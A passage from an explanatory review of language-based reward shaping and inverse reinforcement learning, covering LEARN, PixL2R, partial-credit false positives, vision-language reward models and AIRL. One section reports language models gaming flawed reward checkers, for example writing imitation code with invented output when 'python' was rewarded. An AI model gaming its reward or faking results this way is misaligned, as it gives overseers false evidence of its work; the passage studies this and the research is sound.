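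With these rewards, the agent built more than 30 marines per game by the end of training, compared with about 5 for an agent without the rewards. Waytowich and colleagues also trained an agent that got its extra rewards directly from the hand-written rules. That agent built 30 to 35 marines at first, while the agent with the narration built 25 to 30, but the agent with the narration overtook it after about 70 million of the 90 million training steps.

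This is surprising, because the network had learned the commands only from those same rules. One possible explanation is that the narrated agent also received the vectors for the current command and game state as input, which indicated which step came next and perhaps how close the agent was to completing it. The agent with hand-written rules didn't get this input. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this information from that of the reward.

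However, the rules could not have handled new wording. The researchers replaced each command with a close variant, such as "construct a supply depot" or "prepare a marine unit", and trained a new agent without retraining the network. The agent still built about 25 to 30 marines. The network used word vectors, in which "construct" lies close to "build". The network was less successful with "choose a worker unit", whose vector fell in an ambiguous region between groups of game states.

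### Comparing actions with an instruction

Kaplan's method needs a list of small steps in the right order. Goyal and colleagues wanted to use a single free-form description of the task and reward the agent while it was still following that description. Their system, LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), tracks the agent's behavior only through the buttons it has pressed, without using the screen.

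LEARN first computes an action-frequency vector, which records how often the agent has taken each of eight actions, as a fraction of all its actions so far. After the agent moves left once, the entry for "left" is 1 and the others are 0. If it then moves up, the entries for "left" and "up" are each 0.5. A neural network takes this vector and an encoding of the description, and outputs the probability p_R that the actions and the description are related and the probability p_U that they are unrelated.

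To train the network, Goyal and colleagues took clips of people playing Montezuma's Revenge and asked workers on Mechanical Turk to describe them. The clips come from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, a public collection of human play, according to the notes to *rl-learn*, the code published under the name prasoongoyal. After removing poor descriptions, they had 6,870 descriptions of 2,708 clips. They paired the actions in each clip with its own description to make related examples, and paired actions and descriptions at random to make unrelated ones. Random pairing is easy but produces some wrong labels, since a description of Joe running left in one clip may also fit another.

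The difference between the two probabilities serves as the potential:

Φ = p_R − p_U

The potential Φ ranges from −1 for a clear mismatch to 1 for a clear match. At each step, the agent receives the game's reward plus γΦ(now) − Φ(one step earlier), the usual form of potential-based shaping.

Take the instruction "Jump over the skull while going to the left", from the researchers' own slides, with γ = 0.99. The probabilities in this table are made up for illustration:

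| Action | Shares so far | p_R | Φ | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 0.50 | 0.00 | None |
| Left | Left 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.198 |
| Left | Left 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.002 |
| Jump | Left 67%, jump 33% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.592 |
| Right | Left 50%, jump 25%, right 25% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.404 |

The second step left earns almost nothing because it doesn't change the shares. The jump earns a large bonus, and the step right takes most of it away.

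### Does the bonus leave the best policy unchanged?

The shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state, but LEARN's potential depends on past actions. For example, Joe can reach the same spot in the same game state either by running left all the way or by running right and then back, and the potential differs between the two cases.

Goyal and colleagues dealt with this by adding the action counts to the state in their proof. Shares alone would not be enough, because one more step left changes 1 out of 2 into 2 out of 3, but 50 out of 100 into only 51 out of 101. With the counts included, the state determines the potential and the theorem applies. The game's own reward doesn't depend on the counts, so a policy that was best without them is still among the best. Learning can still become harder, because an agent that sees only the screen can't fully predict a bonus that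 depends on the counts, and part of that bonus looks like random variation.

The proof omits the condition that the potential must be zero wherever an episode stops. Without it, the discounted total keeps Grześ's extra term, γᴺΦ(s_N), which could matter a great deal in these tasks. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and compare an agent that reaches it at step 100 with one that dies at step 10. Without shaping, the first earns 0.370 and the second 0. Now suppose both end with a potential of 0.8, because both did what the instruction described until their episodes ended. If that potential isn't reset to zero, the first agent's total rises from 0.370 to 0.663, and the second's rises from 0 to 0.724, so dying early earns more than reaching the goal.

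The calculation gives the bonus its full weight, as the sample command in *rl-learn* does. At half the weight, reaching the goal would again score higher, at 0.516 to 0.362, although the shaping would still favour some wrong choices. Setting the final potential to zero removes the problem at any weight, but when the episode ends the agent loses all the bonus it has built up.

### What the descriptions added

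For the main experiment, Goyal and colleagues defined 15 tasks in Montezuma's Revenge, each with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The rooms differed from those in LEARN's training data. Workers wrote three descriptions for each task, and the researchers kept them in fairly rough form. One reads "JUMP TO TAKE BONUS WALK RIGHT AND LEFT THE CLIMB DOWNWARDS IN LADDER".

After the same number of steps, agents with the language reward had completed their tasks 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 times for agents without it. Goyal and colleagues report a 60% increase in their published abstract, but these figures give 69%. A few easy tasks that an agent completes repeatedly can heavily affect the average, so the results for individual tasks are more informative. The language reward made learning faster on 11 of the 15 tasks and slower on one.

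An extra reward might also help just by making the agent's behavior more varied, regardless of what the description says. To check whether the network had linked words to actions, the researchers fixed one description at a time, recorded the network's output throughout training, and calculated how closely it correlated with the relative frequency of each action. After testing descriptions such as "move to the left and go under the skulls", they concluded that the network had connected the language to the actions.

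It failed with "jump", however. This may be partly because the input records the share of each action. In the slides' example of three steps left, a jump and three more steps left, jumping makes up only a seventh of the actions. The shares are therefore much alike for runs with and without a jump, even though jumping over a skull decides whether Joe survives.

### What action counts leave out

The action-frequency vector also discards the order of the actions. Three steps left, a jump and three more steps left give the same vector as a jump followed by six steps left, but only the first may clear the skull. LEARN gives the same final potential wherever the jump falls among the six steps, which allows seven different sequences. The vector also can't capture the order specified by "then" in an instruction such as "go to the left and then go down the ladder". Once an agent has finished going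 left, its only signal to climb down is that more "down" actions would bring the shares of each action closer to those in the training clips.

The network also receives no information about objects on the screen. It can learn that descriptions containing "ladder" tend to go with the actions "up" and "down", but it cannot check whether Joe is at a ladder, so an agent that presses "down" in the middle of a platform gets the same bonus as one that climbs.

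The signal also weakens as the episode goes on. The agent's second action can change an action's share of the total by 50 percentage points, while the hundredth can change it by at most one. Late in a long episode, both mistakes and correct actions therefore have very little effect on the bonus.

LEARN works best as a rough preference for certain buttons, which can be quite valuable when the agent would otherwise play randomly. If the goal is below and to the left, an agent that mostly presses "left" and "down" will find it sooner, even if it doesn't know what a skull is.

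### From buttons to pixels

A robot arm's movements vary continuously, so there is no small set of actions to count. *PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) replaced the action counts with video. It uses the images recorded so far from three viewpoints, because one object may hide another from a single camera. A network converts the images into one vector, combines it with the encoded description, and outputs the potential, a score between −1 and 1 for how well the images match the description.

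The researchers tested PixL2R on 13 tasks in which a simulated arm pressed buttons, turned taps and opened windows. They created 100 scenes for each task, with randomly placed objects. A separately trained policy supplied one video per scene, and workers on Mechanical Turk wrote 520 descriptions in all.

For scenes with several objects, Goyal and colleagues made the unrelated examples from descriptions of tasks for the other objects in the scene. If the video shows the arm pressing a button beside a faucet, "turn on the faucet" is the wrong description, and the network has to identify which object the arm is handling. With random pairing, most videos paired with "turn on the faucet" would contain no faucet, so the network could get the right answer by checking for one and ignoring the arm.

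They also changed the network's target from a yes or no to l/L for a matching description and −l/L for a wrong one, where l is the number of frames seen and L is the number in the whole video. In the first few frames, an arm on its way to the button may look just like an arm on its way to the tap, so a yes or no makes little sense that early. After 30 of 120 frames, the target is 0.25 or −0.25, and a mistake produces only a small error. At the end it is 1 or −1. When the network predicts well, the potential rises steadily as the arm carries out the described task, which gives the agent a small bonus throughout the movement.

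The experiments used 39 new scenes, three for each task, with 15 training runs per scene and type of reward. Goyal and colleagues compared a sparse reward for success alone with a dense reward that experts had designed for the task. They then analysed only the 16 scenes where the dense reward clearly worked better than the sparse one, reasoning that the other tasks were presumably too easy or too hard for a language reward to matter. Adding language-based rewards improved results with both types of reward (p = 0.007 for sparse and 0.034 for dense). The selection favours scenes where agents with sparse rewards had done badly, so the comparison with sparse rewards somewhat overstates the benefit of language.

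The gain over the dense reward is more surprising, because that reward already guided the arm towards its goal. The researchers suspected that the experts' rewards were not well tuned. They also removed or changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, with these averages over the 16 scenes:

| Reward | Successful episodes | p-value against dense reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward alone | 79.4 | – |
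| With PixL2R | 126.9 | 0.034 |
| PixL2R without word order | 138.3 | 0.0004 |
| PixL2R with only the latest frame | 133.5 | 0.011 |
| PixL2R with yes-or-no targets | 102.0 | 0.64 |
| PixL2R with one viewpoint | 100.4 | 0.38 |
| PixL2R without frame order | 78.4 | 0.96 |

Averaging the frames removed the whole benefit because it discarded their order, and with it the direction of the arm's movement. The latest frame alone was enough, because it usually shows how far the task has progressed. A single frame might not be enough in an environment where the agent can't see everything at once.

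Word order made no useful difference in PixL2R because most descriptions were as simple as "Push the green button". Kaplan and colleagues had found the opposite in Breakout, where a network that ignored word order did hardly better than guessing. Swapping the nouns in one of their sentences, "The ball is to the right of the paddle", reverses its meaning but keeps the same words. PixL2R's workers rarely mentioned any object except the one the arm was handling, so this problem seldom arose. PixL2R's network had also seen all 13 tasks in training, and the test changed only the layout and the wording.

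## When do language-based rewards slow learning down?

Goyal and colleagues compared LEARN's agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), without the language bonus. PPO has no special method for finding rare rewards. In *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023) argued that language rewards had looked good because they were compared with weak baselines like this one. They gave PPO a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and found that adding a learned language reward then made the agent much worse. They attributed this to agents receiving language rewards for behaviour that matches only part of an instruction.

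### Credit for part of an instruction

Huang and colleagues treat an instruction as a set of constraints on the agent's actions, the states it passes through, and the order of events. Behaviour that meets only some of these constraints is a partial match, and any reward for it is a false positive. Partial matches can still occur when a long instruction is split into short sentences. Even "cut down the tree" contains an action and an object, so an agent that cuts down a bush has done part of what the sentence describes.

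Most language rewards give some credit for partial matches because they reduce the comparison to a single smoothly varying number. Suppose a network represents "pick up the tool" as the vector (1, 0), "fix the machine" as (0, 1), and an instruction to do the first and then the second as their sum, (1, 1). A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An agent that only picks up the tool scores 0.71. An agent that does both things in the wrong order scores 1, because the sum is the same. Real networks are less crude, but many still give credit for unfinished tasks and for steps done in the wrong order.

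Partial credit matters most early in training, when full matches are rare. If an agent completes an instruction in 1 of 100 attempts and half-completes it in 30, half credit gives it 1 point for the complete attempt and 15 for the incomplete ones, so it learns almost entirely from the wrong behaviour.

The paper also contains a theorem about actor-critic algorithms, which train a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of the reward it will collect (the critic). The theorem divides policies into those that reach the goal, those that partly match the instruction but never reach the goal, and the rest, which earn nothing. The policy update then has two terms. The first grows with the average reward for partial matches, and Huang and colleagues interpret it as a pull away from the goal. The second grows with how much more successful policies earn than partial matches, and they interpret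 it as the pull towards the goal. Rewarding partial matches more increases the first term and shrinks the second, so learning should slow down, although the agent should still succeed eventually if full matches earn more.

The theorem assumes that actions have predictable results, that a policy always takes the same action in a given state, and that the network can represent a nearly optimal policy. Training starts from a policy drawn at random, with all value estimates at zero.

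Even under these assumptions, the conclusion doesn't follow. Both terms multiply the same gradient, so they push the policy in the same direction, and their sum is the average reward. In the example above, the terms are 0.155 and 0.005, which add up to the 0.16 points the agent earns per attempt. More partial credit makes this sum larger. A follow-up by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, includes a nearly identical proof in its appendix but marks it as deprecated because a reviewer found it problematic. The evidence against partial credit is therefore mainly experimental.

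### Three rooms in Montezuma's Revenge

Huang and colleagues used three rooms of the game and took their instructions from players' forums. In one room, the agent has to fetch a key and return to a door. Another has laser gates that switch on and off, and the third has ropes, a rolling skull and a torch. The novelty bonus came from random network distillation (RND). Each agent trained for 20 million frames, with ten runs per setting.

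Their learned reward was a classifier trained on about 5,000 of the clips that Goyal's group had collected. Its precision was at most 67%, so at least a third of the matches it detected were wrong. To separate the effect of partial credit from that of poor recognition, the researchers also simulated three rewards by comparing the agent's actions and states with target sequences. The first rewarded only exact matches in the right order. The second also gave a smaller reward for partial matches, and the third did the same but ignored the order of the instructions.

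The scores below measure how early and how often an agent succeeded during training. The last column gives the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal at least once.

| Added to PPO with RND | Key room | Laser room | Torch room | Average | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.633 | 0.201 | 0.817 | 0.550 | 100% |
| Exact reward | 0.571 | 0.433 | 0.821 | 0.608 | 100% |
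| Partial credit | 0.165 | 0.225 | 0.161 | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Partial credit, order ignored | Failed | 0.152 | Failed | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Learned reward | Failed | 0.174 | 0.033 | 0.069 | 16.7% |

PPO without RND failed in every room. Adding the exact reward made it succeed in every run in the key room, with a score of 0.287, but the paper reports this combination only for that room. So a good language reward can make an agent that explores badly succeed, which is consistent with the complaint about weak baselines. But the researchers didn't run LEARN itself with a novelty bonus or use its 15 tasks, so it is still unknown how much of LEARN's gain would remain over a stronger baseline.

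The damage from partial credit is much clearer. Huang and colleagues reported the same results in 2024 and explained that the simulated reward gave the agent a small amount whenever it came within a certain radius of a target. An agent could collect this reward while falling off a ledge near the target, and the agents did visit such dead ends more often. When the reward ignored the order of the instructions, they kept heading for the door to follow the last instruction, without the key that opens it.

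The exact reward did no harm on average, but it slowed learning slightly in the key room. The instructions there tell the agent to go down a ladder and along a conveyor belt, while the agent with only the novelty bonus learned to jump straight to the rope. In the laser room, where the instructions warn the player to wait for the gates to switch off, the exact reward more than doubled the score.

Huang and colleagues note that language helped in the laser room, which they describe as the easier task, but this is true only of the exact reward. The agent with the learned reward reached the goal in only four of ten runs, while the agent without it always did. Partial credit produced about the same average score as no language reward, but half the runs failed.

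### Two kinds of missing detail

The researchers also tested instructions with two kinds of omission. One kind skipped intermediate steps, such as the conveyor belt between the ladder and the rope. This caused no statistically significant slowdown. The remaining steps still gave the agent correct landmarks, and it could work out how to get from one to the next.

In the other test, they removed every action from the instruction and kept only the places, leaving something like "to the ladder, on to the conveyor belt, to the yellow rope". The agent then took longer to find the goal, and its results varied more between runs. It did not already know that people climb ladders and jump to ropes, so it had to discover every action by trial and error. Dropping a few whole steps would be a better way to shorten instructions than dropping all the verbs.

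### Was the reward still potential-based?

The paper presents its language reward as potential-based, with a potential that counts how many instructions the agent has completed:

F = Φ(now) − Φ(one step earlier) / γ

Apart from a constant factor, this is the usual discounted change in potential, so mistakes in it would not change the best policy.

However, the appendix lists a setting that clips the language reward to between 0 and 1. Every negative bonus becomes zero, so the agent is no longer penalized for losing progress. In the corridor example, the potentials are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the discount factor is 0.99, as in the experiments. Under the usual form of shaping, stepping from cell 1 to cell 2 gives a bonus of 0.196 and stepping back gives −0.202. With clipping, stepping back gives 0. Pacing between the two cells forever then gives a total discounted reward of about 9.85, while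 walking straight to the green room gives only 1.37.

The game's episodes lasted at most 1,200 frames, so no agent could pace forever, but the guarantee no longer holds. The simulated rewards don't look potential-based either, since each match earns a fixed positive amount.

The experiment therefore measured the harm from extra positive rewards for wrong behaviour. It didn't test whether a potential-based bonus with the same mistakes would be as harmful. LEARN's bonus was not clipped, so an agent lost it when its actions stopped matching the description. The result applies more directly to methods like Kaplan's, which reward each completed instruction and never take the reward back.

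### Random noise and consistent mistakes

Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN's tolerance for errors by adding random noise to its potential. Agents still learned faster than without language, even when the noise had a standard deviation of up to 1, the potential's maximum. They showed this for only one task.

Random noise in a reward is much less harmful than a consistent error, because it averages out. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 visits to the same ledge is typically off by about 0.1, and over 10,000 visits by about 0.01. A network that rewards a fall near the rope as if the agent had reached it makes the same error on every visit. The agent also learns to repeat whatever is rewarded, so it triggers the error more and more often.

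Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this difference with language models that were learning to add and subtract decimals. A program rewarded correct answers, and the researchers built particular errors into it:

| Error in the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
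| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

Accepting near misses is the closest equivalent to partial credit. After about 50 training steps, almost every wrong answer earned the reward, so the models had little left to learn from. The two keywords had different effects because they encouraged different habits. "Certainly" is a harmless way to open a correct solution, but models rewarded for "python" began to write imitation code with invented output.

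The program's error rate before training did not reliably predict how well the models learned. When the program accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to give answers that were too high or too low. Rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the program rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and still learned arithmetic. But *TinyV* (2025) proved, under some simplifying assumptions, that rejecting correct answers reduces how much a model learns at each step.

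Egashira and colleagues also tried using an exact checker for some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten repaired most of the damage when accuracy had only stalled, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) develops a theory of how different errors affect this type of learning, in which some errors help.

### Rewards from pretrained vision-language models

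A vision-language model can make mistakes similar to those of a classifier trained on a few thousand clips, even though it is trained on large numbers of images or videos with text. In their 2024 study, Huang and colleagues used such models to score how well an agent's behaviour matched an instruction. They first tested the scores on altered examples by playing videos backwards, putting "do not" in front of instructions, swapping the order of two tasks, or cutting one task out. All of these changes should have produced low scores, but the scores stayed high.

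They then trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge, in Minigrid (a grid of rooms where the agent must visit objects in order) and in Crafter (a two-dimensional survival game). The table shows the results for a reward based only on the latest image. Each column has its own scale, and higher is better.

| Added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
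| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Language reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Language reward and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Corrected language reward (BiMI) | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, the agent did worse with the uncorrected language reward than with no language reward. It received the similarity score itself at each step, up to a total of 2 for each instruction, so the reward was not potential-based. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent again earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

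High accuracy on test data didn't prevent this. In Crafter, the reward model's precision was 98%, but that figure came from recordings of skilled play, and a beginner does many things that no expert would. Correct moments are also rare for a beginner. Suppose a model always recognises success and wrongly accepts 1% of failures. On a test set that is half successes, its precision is 99%. An agent that succeeds at one moment in a thousand will still get about ten false rewards for every true one. (Crafter is not the cleanest example, because the agents followed a fixed plan for mining a diamond that didn't tell them what to do when zombies attacked.)

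To compare false negatives with false positives, the researchers started with a perfect simulated reward, then either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or added small false ones over the same percentage of the map. The false positives did more harm. But a map has far more locations than subgoals, so equal percentages meant many more false positives than false negatives.

In the three rooms, a language reward that missed every success would have done less harm than one that gave partial credit. Missing every success is the same as having no language reward, and the agent with only its novelty bonus scored 0.550, against 0.183 with partial credit. This holds only when the agent has other rewards. A household robot whose only reward comes from a command would learn nothing if the system missed every success.

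The study also replaced the deprecated proof with an argument about heuristics, which are estimates of future reward. If a heuristic never overestimates, the error it can add to the agent's policy has a known limit. False positives break that condition, but losing the guaranteed limit doesn't prove that the error grows. The theory is therefore more a reason for caution than an explanation of the measured slowdown.

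The proposed correction, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), gives a reward only once per instruction, and only if the similarity score passes a threshold that about 90% of genuine matches would pass. It also reduces the reward for instructions that seem to be fulfilled very often. For example, if the model detected a match at 30% of the steps in the previous round of training, the reward drops from 1 to 0.7.

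BiMI tripled the score in Minigrid. Combining it with the novelty bonus clearly beat the bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge but made little difference in Minigrid. In Crafter, BiMI made the language reward worse, partly because it reduces the reward for repetition, and an agent there has to repeat actions such as drinking water.

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) reports better results for agents trained only on a language-based reward, without access to the true one. Their true reward also rose, and the researchers never saw it fall while the learned reward kept rising. They noted that this held within their training budget, so longer training might have had a different result.

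### Newer models and robots

Recent models still make the same kinds of error. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a test of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel instead of clearly placing it there, and only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

A simple remedy is to require more confidence. *VLAW* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether a robot succeeded, and counts a "yes" only if the model assigns it a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts. Like BiMI, this approach risks missing some real successes.

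Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, including some in which a robot wiped with an empty gripper, put an object in the wrong place, or achieved something and then undid it. Three evaluators each scored at least half of the failed attempts that missed the intended effect or broke the instructions as high as a typical success. The best evaluators, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, made this mistake much less often.

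Judging progress from moment to moment was harder. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given whole videos, it detected 24% of the moments at which a robot lost progress, and 74% of the losses it reported were real. With pairs of images, it detected 36%, but a third of its reports were correct. Wrong destinations were especially hard to detect, because carrying an object to the wrong place looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction. In one video, a robot that was supposed to put books back knocked over the shelf. Five of nine evaluators lowered their scores, but two ended up giving higher scores than before.

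Liang and colleagues concluded that the best evaluators can pick out successful attempts from a collection of recordings, but that none is yet reliable enough for reward shaping, where the agent can learn to exploit any consistent mistake. Their benchmark used recordings and did not train any robots, so they cite CriticHack for the effect on training. In that experiment, optimising a policy against a fixed learned reward made the robot succeed more often but also handle the wrong object more often.

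## How can a reward be learned from commands and demonstrations?

MacGlashan's robots inferred rewards from demonstrations, but they could only choose among tasks that a designer had written down. A neural network that calculates the reward directly from the robot's observations and the command doesn't need such a list. To train one, researchers need many commands, each with recordings of somebody carrying it out, and a rule for adjusting the network until its rewards explain the recorded behavior.

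### Maximum-entropy IRL

The usual rule comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers. They pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere "explains" any behaviour, since every route is then equally good. They also had to allow for drivers who don't always take the best route. Their model assumes that a person follows the path τ with probability

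P(τ) = e^(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the total reward along the path and Z is the sum of e^(R) over all possible paths. Each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The name refers to a principle from statistics: of all the distributions that match the demonstrations on average, this one adds the fewest further assumptions.

Suppose three routes from A to B have the same total reward, and two of them share their first street. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The formula that Babeş-Vroman's group used compares one action at a time, so it gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the other two, only because those two fork later. On 7,403 test trips around Pittsburgh, the maximum-entropy model predicted at least 90% of the driver's route in 53.0% of cases. The figure was 50.4% for a model that compared single actions and 43.1%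 for choosing the fastest route.

To fit the reward, the program repeatedly compares the demonstrator with a learner that follows the current reward. The gradient, which is the direction in which to change the reward, is

Σ [ρ_D(s, a) − ρ_R(s, a)] × ∇R(s, a)

Here ρ_D is how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, ρ_R is how often the learner does, and ∇R is the gradient of the reward with respect to the network's weights. The update raises the reward for actions the demonstrator takes more often than the learner in a given state, and lowers it for those the learner takes more often.

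For example, ten people hear "go to the green room". Nine go there and one ends up in the blue room by mistake. If each room has its own reward and the learning rate is 1, fitting proceeds like this:

| Round | Reward, green | Reward, blue | Learner goes to green | Demonstrators minus learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 69% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.61 | −0.61 | 77% | 0.13 |
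| End | 1.10 | −1.10 | 90% | 0 |

Fitting stops when the learner goes to the green room as often as the people did. Only the difference of 2.2 between the two rewards matters, so rewards of 102.2 and 100 would fit equally well.

### One reward network for many houses

*From Language to Goals* (Fu et al., 2019) adds the command as an input to the reward network, so that a single network can supply the reward for every task. The simulated robot sees four small images, one in each compass direction. The same image network processes all four and sums the results into a vector of 32 numbers. A recurrent encoder turns the command into another vector of 32 numbers. The reward network multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and a final layer converts the products into the reward.

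Multiplying the image and command vectors lets the command determine which image features affect the reward. Suppose one entry of the image vector responds to cups and another to beds, and both are 1 because the robot sees both objects. If "go to the cup" has the entries (1, 0), the product is (1, 0) and only the cup affects the reward. Joining the vectors end to end worked about as well as multiplying them. The choice between these operations mattered less than having the image network keep only the strongest response to each feature anywhere in the picture. Replacing that step with an ordinary layer lowered success on the training tasks from 67.3% to 53.1%.

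The images were also easier to interpret than photographs. Each pixel carried one of 61 labels, such as "bed", so the network didn't have to recognise a bed from its colours and shape.

Computing the gradient requires knowing how a learner would behave under the current reward, which changes after every update. To avoid repeated trial and error, Fu and colleagues divided each house into a grid and gave the training program a complete map. The program could then calculate the best policy exactly, along with how often that policy would visit each state. The reward network takes only images and words as input, so it needs no map. A robot in a new house can compute rewards as it moves around and learn from them by ordinary reinforcement learning.

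The data contained 1,413 tasks in 76 house layouts. Of these, 697 were navigation tasks ("go to X") and 716 involved moving an object ("move X to Y"). All the commands followed templates. For each training task, the program generated ten demonstrations from the best policy. The researchers trained the network on 1,004 tasks and kept two test sets, one with 236 new combinations of objects and places in the training houses and one with 173 tasks in houses not used in training.

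They compared the learned reward with three alternatives. The first was a network fitted directly to the true reward, which nobody would have in practice. The second was a cloned policy, which learns to copy the best action in each situation. The third was GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), in which a network called a discriminator learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and its output serves as the reward. For all the methods based on rewards, a planner with a map of the house computed the final policy. The success rates were:

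| Method | Training tasks | New tasks | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fitted to the true reward | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |
| Reward learned from demonstrations | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| GAIL | 66.9% | 49.8% | 28.3% |
| Cloned policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |

GAIL did as well as the learned reward on the training tasks but worse in new houses. Theory predicts this. Once the learner imitates the demonstrator perfectly, GAIL's discriminator can't distinguish them and outputs 0.5 everywhere, so it no longer contains information about the goal.

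When the task was to move an object, the learned reward often mistakenly gave the robot something like partial credit for reaching the destination while still holding the object. Some commands were also ambiguous, for instance when a house had two beds and the robot couldn't ask which one the person meant.

### What happens without a map

Fu and colleagues then replaced the planner with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network and takes occasional random actions. This is the situation of a robot in an unmapped house. They also tried DQN with potential-based shaping, using the optimal value of each state as the potential. That potential requires a map, so it served only to find out what was going wrong. In new houses, the results were:

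| Reward | Exact planning | DQN with shaping | DQN alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the true reward | 65.7% | 57.5% | 9.2% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 36.4% | 14.9% | 8.0% |

Most of the drop comes from sparse rewards. An agent that had to find the goal by chance within 30 steps gained little even from the reward fitted to the ground truth. Shaping solved most of this problem for the fitted reward but not for the one learned from demonstrations. The houses being new had little to do with the drop, since DQN alone also succeeded on only 8.0% of the training tasks with the learned reward.

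The researchers suspected that noise in the learned reward explained this difference. Suppose the reward in the corridor is 10 in the green room and, because of a small error, 0.05 for every step in cell 1. A planner compares whole routes and still chooses the green room, because 30 steps in cell 1 earn at most 1.5. A learner that has never reached the green room has only received the 0.05 rewards, so it learns to stay in cell 1. IRL training does little to remove such errors, because they don't change what the planner does.

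### Do rewards transfer better than policies?

On their project page, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues make the same argument for rewards as MacGlashan's group. They use the example of two mazes, where a policy copied from one runs into a wall in the other.

The results of 36.4% and 8.5% come from an uneven comparison. The planner had a complete map of each new house, while the cloned policy saw only four images of its surroundings and had no memory. If the cup was two rooms away, the policy had no way to know which door to take, however well it understood the command. Without a map, the learned reward led to success on 8.0% of tasks, compared with 8.5% for the cloned policy. The experiment is good evidence that a learned reward can recognise goals in unfamiliar houses, but its advantage over the cloned policy depended on the map.

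Using the reward also required new training. DQN received the robot's position and direction but no command, so it had to be trained separately for every task in every house, whereas the cloned policy could start moving at once. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may be preferable where training in the new place would take too long or be unsafe.

In an earlier paper, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) give stronger evidence for transfer, though without language. They trained agents in one environment and then changed it. In one test, they moved a wall in a small maze to block the old route. In the other, they shrank and disabled two legs of a four-legged simulated "ant". New policies trained on the transferred reward, without a map, reached the goal in the maze and made the ant crawl forward on its two remaining legs.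 The ant scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for training on the true reward. A policy copied from the healthy ant didn't move forward and scored −58.8.

This worked only when the reward depended on states and not on actions, because a reward for actions can merely encode the old policy. Suppose a robot is in cell 2 of the corridor, where stepping right is worth 0.9 and stepping left 0.729. IRL may learn the shaped reward of 0 for "right" and −0.171 for "left", which fits the demonstrations perfectly. If somebody then swaps the motor cables, "right" moves the robot left. The learned reward is still higher for "right", so the robot drives away from the green room.

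The method, AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), separates the goal from the shaping. Its discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator:

D = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s. If e^f is 0.8 and this probability is 0.2, D is 0.8. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), or about 1.39, so it takes the action more often. When the probability reaches 0.8, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0. At this point GAIL has no useful reward left, but AIRL still has f. The h part of f absorbs the shaping, and the g part is the reward to use in a new environment. Fu, Luo and Levine proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable results, and the states are suitably connected.

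Leaving actions out of the reward lowers performance when they matter. On a simulated running task with no change of environment, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on actions and 891.9 with one that couldn't.

### Instructions written by people

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2021) combined AIRL with human-written instructions. It used Room-to-Room, a collection of 7,189 routes through photographs of 90 real buildings. Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote three instructions for each route, averaging 29 words each. One begins "Head indoors and take the hallway to the living room." Unlike Fu's commands, these instructions describe the way as well as the destination, which makes them easier for a policy to follow in an unfamiliar building.

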